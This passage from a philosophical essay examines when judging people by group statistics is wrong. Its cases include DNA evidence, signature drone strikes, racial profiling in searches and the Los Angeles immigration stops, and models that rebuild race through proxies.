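People who object to being judged by group statistics often claim a right to be treated as individuals. The judges who ruled against the Los Angeles pension scheme stressed that the law protects the individual, which on a simple reading means that nobody should judge a person by what is true of others. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), replies that this would rule out almost any judgement. An employer prefers an applicant with good references because people with good references have usually worked well. Even a supervisor who has watched someone work for a year must assume that people tend to keep working as they have so far.

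Lippert-Rasmussen suggests a more modest interpretation: treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get. By this standard, the woman at the Cosmos Club was at fault, and so were the managers who ignored the GED and relied on race. But group statistics can also be relevant information. On this reading, the help desk treats an older applicant as an individual if it looks at her test result *and* her age, and might fail to do so if it ignores her age.

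Benjamin Eidelson thinks this misses what people resent. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), he ties the demand to respect for a person's autonomy, the capacity to shape one's life through one's choices. To show this respect, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used that capacity, if it is relevant and not too hard to get. A decision-maker who predicts what the person will choose must also not treat the person as if the choice were not up to them.

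References can pass this test, even though employers also generalize from them, because they record what the applicant did. Hinsch's young woman also has a clearer complaint, because she decides for herself whether to leave work for her family. Still, an employer who thinks "she is free to stay, but one in five women in her position leaves" has not obviously denied that she can choose. Eidelson can object if the employer gives her record too little weight, but Hinsch's employer, as described earlier, gave it exactly the weight it deserved.

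Eidelson's appeal to autonomy also has little to offer when the predicted outcome is not a choice. Predicting that a woman will live to 85, for example, does not insult her autonomy. For such cases, Eidelson also argues that a practice can be disrespectful because of its social meaning. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies this idea to algorithms and draws an awkward conclusion. If the wrong depends partly on the stigma a practice reinforces and the message it sends, then secret discrimination may sometimes be morally neutral. Sahlgren accepts this but argues that other principles, such as accountability, count against secrecy. Many people will find it hard to believe that an employer could make a proxy harmless by hiding it.

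### DNA and the price of refusing evidence

The spectator's defenders have to explain why courts accept DNA evidence, which is also statistical. In Ross's example, a stranger assaults someone in a park, and the victim cannot describe the attacker. DNA from the scene matches a profile that was on file for another reason, and there is no other evidence. A forensic scientist can say only how unlikely such a match would be by chance.

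A rare match can seem more conclusive than it is. Thomson imagines a killer who is one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall, and a defendant with all four features, which only one man in ten million shares. If there are a billion men in the world, 100 fit the description, so on that evidence alone there is a 1 per cent chance that the defendant is the killer. The same is true of DNA. If 30 million men could have committed the assault and one in ten million shares the profile, about three innocent men would match, and the suspect's probability of guilt would be about 25 per cent. If only one in ten billion shares it, the probability is over 99 per cent.

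Thomson can accept the second match. The attacker left the sample, so his DNA explains what the laboratory found, and the profile is rare enough to distinguish the suspect from everyone else, while the crowd figure applies equally to every spectator. Enoch and colleagues add that a DNA match is sensitive, since if the suspect had not been the attacker, his DNA would most probably not have been there. The philosopher Martin Smith, however, requires evidence that would need some special explanation if it turned out to be misleading. Ross notes that DNA on its own does not meet this standard, because random matches sometimes just happen. The DNA example is therefore a good reply to anyone who objects to all statistical evidence, but it gives little support to judging people by their group.

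A stronger objection is that refusing informative evidence causes more mistakes. At the rodeo the difference is trivial, since ruling against everybody produces 499 errors and ruling for everybody produces 501. But at the stadium, where ten people in 1,000 paid, the figures are 10 and 990. Refusing the evidence can also harm victims. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, considers lawsuits over drugs and industrial negligence where one of a group of firms caused the harm but nobody can show which. If courts reject bare statistics in such cases, people who have certainly been wronged may get nothing, which Ross regards as a serious injustice.

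The best reply is that a decision-maker often has options besides accepting or ignoring the figure. Each drug firm could pay in proportion to its market share, so that none pays for the whole harm on the basis of a probability. The stadium could issue receipts, and an employer could offer a trial period. Where no such alternative exists and the stakes are moderate, the objection seems right. Enoch and colleagues concede this point when they say that concern for knowledge alone never justifies extra errors in the law.

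### When a model mixes conduct with category

All these accounts are easiest to apply when someone can identify the evidence, but a trained model may combine thousands of inputs, many of which record both what people do and what groups they belong to. Working part time is a choice, but the car insurer's model also used it as a sign of being a woman. Volunteering at a mosque is conduct, but it also reveals religion and probably ethnicity. An employer could therefore describe almost any model as judging people by their own behaviour.

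But evidence about a person's conduct is not automatically the right kind of evidence. If a militant changes his SIM card because he is hiding, Thomson would count the change as evidence that he is a militant. Another man might change his because he found a cheaper tariff. The model's data show the same behaviour in both cases, so its inference depends on how often hiding is the reason. Eidelson would ask a slightly different question, whether the model responds to what the person's choice shows about him or to the group of people who make the same choice.

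Developers can sometimes separate an input's role as a cause of the target from its role as a sign of the group, as the car insurer did by averaging over sex and Karvonen and Marks did by removing the race direction from a model's activations. Neither method works perfectly, and when one input plays both roles, it may be impossible to tell how much of its weight comes from each. These limits are a reason to test models before relying on them, but they do not show that the distinction is meaningless.

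*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) points out that the gatecrasher puzzle misdescribes real trials, which do not start with a defendant and then ask whether he committed some vaguely specified act. SKYNET and Lavender were much more like the puzzle, because they scored whole populations without a particular act to explain. They therefore lacked a protection that courts have, since an investigator who begins with a bombing can at least ask whether the suspect was there.

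### Killing on a probability

Signature strikes raise the same problem, with lives at stake. Philosophers who write about defensive killing say that a person is *liable* to be killed if he has lost his right not to be. Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, describes a common view that people lose this right by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. Being a man of military age does not make someone responsible for such a threat. Sex and age can at most be evidence that someone is liable, and strong evidence against an innocent man does not make him liable.

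Chapa's *The Limits of Liability in War* contrasts this view with that of the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who held that a soldier acts wrongly by fighting in an unjust war only if its injustice is obvious to him. The two views can be combined for a drone crew. If the crew had excellent evidence and killed a shepherd, they may not deserve blame, but they still violated his right. A high probability can justify risking such a violation, but it can't remove the risk.

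How high the probability must be depends on what is at stake on each side. Let H be how bad it is to kill an innocent person and B the good that comes from killing a fighter. The expected good outweighs the expected harm only if the probability is greater than

H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose that killing one innocent person is as bad as failing to save five, because killing is worse than letting die. If the average fighter would otherwise kill one person, H is 5 and B is 1, and the threshold is 83 per cent. If only one fighter in five would ever kill anyone, B falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 96 per cent. Chapa argues that even the death of someone who is liable is still bad and must be outweighed, which would push the threshold higher. No single figure is right for every strike, but 29 per cent is far too low on any assumptions like these. The formula also implies that commanders need better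 evidence against a junior militant than against a senior one, but according to Heller, their evidence against junior militants was usually worse.

Sex and age could still count as evidence alongside conduct. The table extends the example of the invented district from the discussion of signature strikes, where each behavioural signature is twenty times as common among fighters as among other people. The signatures are independent of one another.

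| Signatures observed | Probability from conduct and place | With sex and age added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 29% |
| Two | 67% | 89% |
| Three | 98% | 99% |

With a threshold of 83 per cent, counting sex and age would make the difference between killing a man who shows two signatures and sparing him. Whatever he has done, the last step towards killing him would rest on traits that he can't change and shares with thousands of innocent neighbours. The incentive argument is strongest here, because a man can stay out of a militants' compound but can't stop being a man of 25. The more his sex and age count against him, the less he gains by avoiding anything suspicious.

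One defensible rule would let sex and age cancel a strike but never supply the margin that permits it. Finding out that the person is a woman would still cancel the strike, and a man could not be struck until the evidence of his conduct was strong enough without his sex and age. Commanders would have to wait for a third signature, and some fighters would escape in the meantime. The rule would also still use group statistics, because the middle column starts from the share of fighters in the whole district. But it gives up little once there is enough evidence of conduct, because the demographic proxy then adds almost nothing, just as the group mean loses its weight in Phelps's formula when the test is good.

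Morality may require waiting for that evidence anyway. Thomson observes that if you ask her whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, she can reasonably say yes because she put some there that morning. But if her being wrong would cause you a terrible loss, she should get up and look. Most philosophers also accept that defensive killing is permissible only if it is necessary. Suppose a crew has followed 100 men, each with a 67 per cent probability of being a fighter. Another day of watching would show which men are fighters, but one fighter in ten would get away. Waiting would spare 33 innocent men and let about seven fighters escape.

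Firing can be wrong even without a failure to investigate, since a commander who has no way of learning more should still not fire at 29 per cent. A commander can also fail to investigate when the victim is in fact a fighter. Like the jurors with the coin, a commander who fires on a hunch and happens to kill a militant has still treated him unjustly, at least if Thomson is right, although the militant may have had no right to be spared. Vitoria excused common soldiers from investigating whether their war was just, since an army could hardly function otherwise, but he held that rulers had a duty to find out. The officials who choose the signatures are in the rulers' position, because they decide how long a crew must watch and whether anyone goes afterwards to ask who the dead were.

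## Whether the wrong lies in who bears the errors

Several philosophers look for the wrong in what a practice does to the people who bear its errors, or in its public meaning, while those who blame the kind of evidence ask how a decision-maker reasoned about one person. A man whom the police have just searched for the third time this year might accept that each officer had sensible grounds, but still object that the police keep mistakenly searching him and his neighbours and hardly ever people across town.

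### Equal success, unequal searches

Suppose police search cars for illegal guns in an imaginary city with two groups of 10,000 drivers each. In group A, 6 per cent of drivers carry an illegal gun, compared with 2 per cent in group B. Officers search anyone who seems suspicious enough, and they count being in group A as one reason for suspicion.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with an illegal gun | 600 | 200 |
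| Searches in a year | 1,500 | 300 |
| Guns found | 300 | 60 |
| Innocent drivers searched | 1,200 | 240 |
| Share of innocent drivers searched | 12.8% | 2.4% |

One search in five succeeds in both groups, so the police don't search A's drivers on weaker evidence than B's. Yet an innocent driver from A is five times as likely to be searched in a given year. If each year's risk is independent of the last, police will search 74 per cent of A's innocent drivers at least once in ten years, but only 22 per cent of B's.

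Equal success rates don't even show that the groups behave differently. If 4 per cent of drivers in each group had guns, the police could still get the results in the middle three rows by looking much harder in A than in B, finding 75 per cent of the guns in A and 15 per cent in B. Innocent drivers from A would again face five times as many searches as innocent drivers from B.

### The Los Angeles immigration stops

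In June 2025, armed, masked immigration agents began raiding car washes, farms, bus stops and places where day labourers wait for work in and around Los Angeles. A federal judge temporarily barred them from stopping people based solely on four factors: apparent ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, location and type of work. In September, the US Supreme Court suspended her order while the government appealed (*Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, 2025). The Court gave no reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote.

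An agent needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, which requires much less than a 50 per cent probability. Kavanaugh wrote that ethnicity alone is not enough for reasonable suspicion but can be a "relevant factor" alongside others. He said that about 10 per cent of the region's 20 million people are in the country illegally. He also thought that stops are a small burden on lawful residents, because agents question them briefly and let them go.

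Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that nearly 47 per cent of the area's population is Latino. Even if all 2 million people without legal status were Latino, they would make up only 21 per cent of the area's 9.4 million Latinos, so ethnicity alone could not establish that someone lacked legal status. The other 7.4 million would be there lawfully, and under a policy of stopping only Latinos, everyone stopped by mistake would be one of them.

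Other factors could raise the probability that a Latino person lacks legal status. If waiting for day work were four times as common among Latinos without legal status as among other Latinos, that factor would raise the probability from 21 per cent to 52. Kavanaugh appealed to "common sense" on this point, but Stanford Law School's *Whose Common Sense?* objects that judges in immigration cases have long substituted common sense for facts.

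The precedent Kavanaugh relied on has a similar weakness. In 1975 the Court allowed agents near the Mexican border to count "Mexican appearance" as a factor. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices were especially swayed by officials' claim that 85 per cent of unauthorised migrants were Mexican. But that figure is little help in estimating what share of people of Mexican ancestry were unauthorised.

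Sotomayor's main objection, which doesn't depend on the probability, is that facts describing "a very large category of presumably innocent" people cannot justify a stop, as an earlier ruling she cited had held. Suppose a witness sees one of five men in a bar hide a gun but can't tell which. Each man has a 20 per cent chance of being the culprit, which is about the highest probability the ethnic profile could give. Acting on the witness's report exposes four innocent men to a search on one evening, while acting on the profile exposes 7.4 million people for as long as the policy lasts.

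She also disputed that the stops were brief. Two of the plaintiffs had tried to explain that they were citizens. Agents pushed one against a fence with his arms twisted behind his back, and took the other from his job to a warehouse for questioning.

In December 2025 Kavanaugh wrote in another case that officers must not make "interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity". Epps (2025), in *More thoughts on Justice Kavanaugh's views on race, the Fourth Amendment*, considers whether "interior" was meant to allow ethnic profiling near a border. But the government treats anywhere within 100 miles of a border as close enough for certain searches, and that area arguably includes Los Angeles as well as Chicago, where the December case arose. Kavanaugh may have meant to rule out only stops based on ethnicity *alone*.

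In February 2026 the trial judge in the Los Angeles lawsuit, Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong, let most of the case go ahead and called the government's portrayal of the Supreme Court's decision "false", as Mealey's reported in *Government's Portrayal Of High Court Ruling In LA Patrols Case Is 'False'* (2026). In October she issued a new preliminary injunction, which is not a final decision. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) finds that the plaintiffs can likely prove a policy of stopping people just because they look Latino, or Latino and working class.

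The injunction covers seven counties but exempts ports of entry and checkpoints. According to *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026), agents may not stop people solely because they look Latino and poor, so agents can apparently still consider ethnicity alongside other evidence. The government has appealed, as Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*.

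Frimpong's evidence included recordings and messages in which agents used racial slurs. Agents who talk this way may be acting from contempt, so the stops are not a clear example of statistical discrimination. It is harder to say whether the same stops would be wrong if agents who showed no contempt made them using accurate statistics.

### How much harm comes from background racism?

The philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser defended some racial profiling, but not abusive policing, in a 2004 article. They assumed that some racial groups commit certain crimes at higher rates and that stopping their members more often helps to reduce crime. In their view, most of the harm attributed to profiling comes from the racism around it. A search hurts a Black driver partly because it reminds him of other kinds of mistreatment, they argued, and much of that hurt would remain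 if the police stopped profiling.

This is a useful warning against blaming profiling for everything wrong with race relations. But it doesn't show that the police may ignore the hurt. If a nurse gives penicillin to a patient she knows is allergic, most of the harm comes from the allergy, but she is still to blame for all of it. Suppose searching a driver would cause one unit of distress in a society without racism but causes five in this one. A police chief deciding whether to order the search should count all five, except any distress the driver would have suffered without it.

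The political philosopher Annabelle Lever replied in 2005 that profiling and racism are harder to separate than Risse and Zeckhauser suppose, because profiling helps sustain racism. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, cite her later argument that profiling can encourage people to think of some races as naturally criminal. They also cite the philosopher Adam Hosein, who argues that profiling makes people distrust the state and can alienate them from their own political institutions. These effects could undermine profiling as a policy, since police depend on witnesses who trust them.

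In 2006 Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offered another reply, based on who is citing the statistics. A kidnapper may be right that parents should pay because their child is in danger, but he can't decently use that argument, since he created the danger. Similarly, if a majority has kept a minority poor, and poverty explains the minority's higher crime rate, the majority can't decently use that rate to justify the searches. This reply is strong against a government that could reduce the poverty, but weaker against a patrol officer, who can't, or against residents of the same poor districts who want the guns off their streets.

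### Demeaning people and keeping them down

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Deborah Hellman argued that treating groups differently is wrong when it demeans people, that is, when someone with some power over them treats them as having less moral worth. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it means in a particular society, and the actor's intentions don't settle that. Davies and Douglas compare this to shopping, where a customer who hands over money and takes the chocolate has bought it even if she thought she was doing something else.

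On this view, an act that demeans people is wrong even if the statistics behind it are accurate. A teacher who seats pupils by race probably demeans them, even if she has found that it keeps the class quieter, whereas seating them by surname demeans nobody. The history of searching Black drivers because of their race gives the practice a similar meaning, while charging young men more for car insurance has no such history. It is hard to decide what an act means when people disagree. Police may see a search as part of looking for guns, while the driver may see it as an accusation against everyone who looks like him.

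Hellman's account can explain a case that is difficult for people who think the wrong lies in an act's effects. Suppose an officer, out of contempt, checks the number plates of Latino drivers against a database. He finds nothing, stops nobody, and no one learns of it. The checks did no harm, so if only harm matters, he wronged nobody. A defender of the effects view can reply that a general practice of such checks would lead to unequal stops, and that the officer took part in that practice. This reply covers most real officers, but not one whose checks were unique and had no consequences. Hellman can say that the officer's act was demeaning even though the drivers never found out.

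Sophia Moreau shifts attention from the meaning of an act to people's standing in society. In *Faces of Inequality*, she argues that discrimination is wrong for several reasons. It can unfairly *subordinate* people, giving their group less power and authority than others or marking it as deserving less consideration. It can deny people *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to decide how to live without having to count their race or sex as a disadvantage. It can also deny them goods they need to participate as equals.

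All of these complaints can stand even if the statistic is accurate. A Latino citizen in Los Angeles may start carrying his passport to work, avoid speaking Spanish at the bus stop, or turn down a job at a car wash. He has lost some of his freedom even if no agent ever stops him, so a count of mistaken stops would not include that loss. Sotomayor similarly wrote that making a whole class of people carry proof of their status creates "second-class citizenship".

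On Moreau's account, whether a search subordinates people depends heavily on context. A single search by an officer in an otherwise equal society would hardly subordinate anyone. The same search can do so where the group being searched already has little influence over the police, because its members can't easily get the policy changed. Risse and Zeckhauser's distinction therefore does little to excuse the police, since background racism is part of what makes the search subordinating.

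### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman has since developed a second idea. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) distinguishes two ways injustice gets into data. It can make the data inaccurate, as the help desk supervisors' unfair ratings did. It can also cause the facts themselves, which the data then record accurately. Correcting the data does not address this second problem, which will become a larger share of the whole as data collection improves.

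One of Hellman's examples is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Women in Amy's situation are more likely to be killed, so a life insurer that wants accurate prices will charge her more. The insurer didn't abuse her, but it uses the abuse as its reason for the price, and the abuse now costs her money as well. Hellman says that someone *compounds* an injustice by acting on it, or on its immediate consequences, in a way that makes the victim worse off. She thinks this always counts as a reason against the act, though other reasons can outweigh it.

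The principle applies readily to the gun searches if A's higher rate of carrying guns results from decades of discrimination in housing and jobs. But Amy was herself the victim of the abuse that raised her risk, whereas an innocent driver from A may have grown up rich and never owned a gun. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman applies the principle to the correlation itself, arguing that if earlier injustice probably explains why sex predicts something, courts should presume that the state may not use sex to predict it. The same reasoning would protect the rich driver from a racial profile.

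Hellman's principle is less helpful in the case of the Latino citizen in Los Angeles. Many migrants without legal status come from Mexico and Central America because those countries are close and wages there are lower. Some of that may have unjust causes, but it would take a long historical argument to show that the stops are wrong on Hellman's principle. The objection that they demean or subordinate people is much more direct. The principle would also provide little basis for objecting to charging women more for pensions, unless some injustice explains why they live longer.

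The biggest problem with Hellman's account is that it covers so many predictions. Her second example is Aliyah, who lacks skills because the state underfunded her school. In Hellman's view, an employer who rejects her for lack of skill compounds that injustice, even if he knows nothing about her school. In a third example, Darnell earns less because employers discriminate against him, and a lender who then uses his credit history instead of his salary may also compound the injustice. If a credit record is closely enough connected to the original wrong to compound it, so are most test scores, medical records and job histories in an unequal society.

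Hellman answers that compounding an injustice is only one reason against a decision, and other reasons can outweigh it. An airline, for instance, can point to the danger of hiring an unskilled pilot. This avoids absurd results, but it often leaves the decision open unless we have some idea of how much the reason weighs. It is most useful when the harm is easy to avoid. An employer with two tests that predict performance about equally well should prefer the one that depends less on schooling, and an employer who could train Aliyah in a week should probably do so.

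### Rules that ask too much of some people

In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch describes discrimination as a social practice whose rules impose unreasonable burdens on people. He doesn't think the grounds of a decision, such as ethnicity or sex, explain why discrimination is wrong. He sees nothing wrong in itself with using statistical profiles, which everyone does, but a sound profile can still have unfair or unjust results.

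One way to test whether a burden is unreasonable is to compare it with the burdens the alternatives would place on other people. Suppose the police in the example ignored group membership and searched on conduct alone. They might find the same 360 guns while searching 9 per cent of innocent drivers in both groups. That would spare about 350 innocent drivers in A each year but subject about 640 more in B to searches, a net increase of 290.

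Someone who only counts errors will prefer the profile. But A's drivers can reply that a fifth search does more harm than a first, and that B's drivers would be accepting a lower risk than they now expect A's drivers to bear. The reply is strong if officers hold people for hours and weaker if each search takes two minutes, so it matters a great deal whether Kavanaugh or Sotomayor described the Los Angeles stops correctly.

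Concern about unequal burdens can also go too far. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, argues that a disparity between groups is unjust in itself only if strict equality is the right theory of justice, and that strict equality is open to a "levelling down" objection. The police could equalise the burdens by searching about 1,000 more innocent drivers from B, but this would help nobody. He adds that group averages hide differences within groups, whereas justice is owed to individuals. Hinsch's emphasis on burdens avoids the levelling down objection, because a pointless search is an unreasonable burden on whoever undergoes it.

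### If a model rebuilds race without being given it

These accounts differ on models that use race indirectly, through other variables. Davies and Douglas consider software that some judges use in sentencing to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Older tools rely on a few factors that people chose, such as age and marital status. A model trained on much more data might learn a *perfect proxy* for race, a combination of factors so informative that adding race would change nobody's risk classification. Davies and Douglas ask whether using such a proxy would be as wrong as using race itself.

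| Where the wrong lies | Is the perfect proxy as wrong as race? |
|---|---|
| Using traits that people can't control | Not clearly less wrong, since the proxy may use such traits too |
| The decision-maker's disrespectful attitudes | Depends on the person's motives |
| Public meaning | Plausibly yes, once people know about the proxy |
| Who receives which sentence | Yes, because the classifications are identical |
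| Humiliation and stigma | Perhaps less wrong if people don't know |

Someone who cares about intentions will therefore want to know why officials chose the software. A judge who uses it in good faith shows no contempt, but a prejudiced official might choose a proxy to hide his motives. The last row seems to count in favor of secrecy, as Sahlgren's argument about stigma did, but Davies and Douglas reply that a democracy should not sentence people by methods that the public can't examine.

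An invented example supports the answer based on public meaning. The people of Springfield, who are all white, hate everyone from the next town, Shelbyville, though none of them has been there. One of them finally visits and discovers that everyone in Shelbyville is Black and that racism drove the town's founders out of Springfield. Once this is common knowledge, "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" takes on a racist meaning, even when said by someone who hasn't heard the news. The racist meaning would be much less clear if Shelbyville were only 55 per cent Black.

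The example is persuasive for a feature that picks out exactly the members of one race, but the definition of a perfect proxy also covers other features. If poverty fully explained the link between race and reoffending, adding race to a model with an excellent measure of poverty wouldn't improve its predictions either. The poverty measure would then be a "perfect proxy" even though it wouldn't distinguish a poor Black offender from a poor white one. Using it might still compound an injustice or lead to unequal sentences, but it is hard to see why it would have the same meaning as sentencing people by race.

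A better proxy doesn't always increase the disparity. Davies and Douglas imagine a group whose poverty makes reoffending more likely but whose close families make it less likely. A crude tool that measures only poverty would overestimate the group's risk, and a model that captured both factors would give a lower estimate. They conclude that removing race from the inputs may not make the practice any less wrong, and that this weakens the case against letting developers use race to correct a model.

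### Men of military age

Accounts based on subordination and history best explain why it is wrong to profile groups that have long had less power. They are harder to apply to young people and men. Young drivers pay more for insurance, but most people are young at some point, so the burden roughly evens out over a lifetime. Men's higher car premiums don't even out in this way, yet few people think they demean men or keep them down.

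The men whom American drones killed in Pakistan and Yemen bore a far heavier burden. Moreau could reply that they were subordinated as villagers in a poor region with no say over American policy. Hellman could reply that counting an unidentified dead man as a combatant treats his innocence as not worth checking. Both replies are plausible. But the women of the same villages had no more say than the men, so subordination doesn't explain what was wrong with using sex and age to choose targets among the villagers.

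The loss of deliberative freedom comes closer to describing the wrong. If travelling in a group, carrying a customary rifle or attending a wedding could get a young man killed, he has to count his sex and age as a risk whenever he leaves home. But this account is also incomplete, because the 12 men in the convoy near Radda lost much more than the freedom to plan their journeys.

An account based on unreasonable burdens can start from what a strike does to the person it kills, without having to show that men are an oppressed group. In the invented district, striking everyone who showed the behavioural signature would kill 588 men who were not fighters. Spreading the errors more evenly by killing women as well would only add to the dead. Much of the complaint about gun searches is that the same people keep bearing a burden that would be tolerable if everyone shared it, whereas a shepherd's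 complaint about being killed by a missile doesn't depend on how often it happens to anyone else.

The people whom fighters would otherwise kill also have a claim to protection, so this account can't rule out every strike. But if commanders decline to watch for another day because the man on the screen is 25, they make him bear a risk of death to save themselves time.
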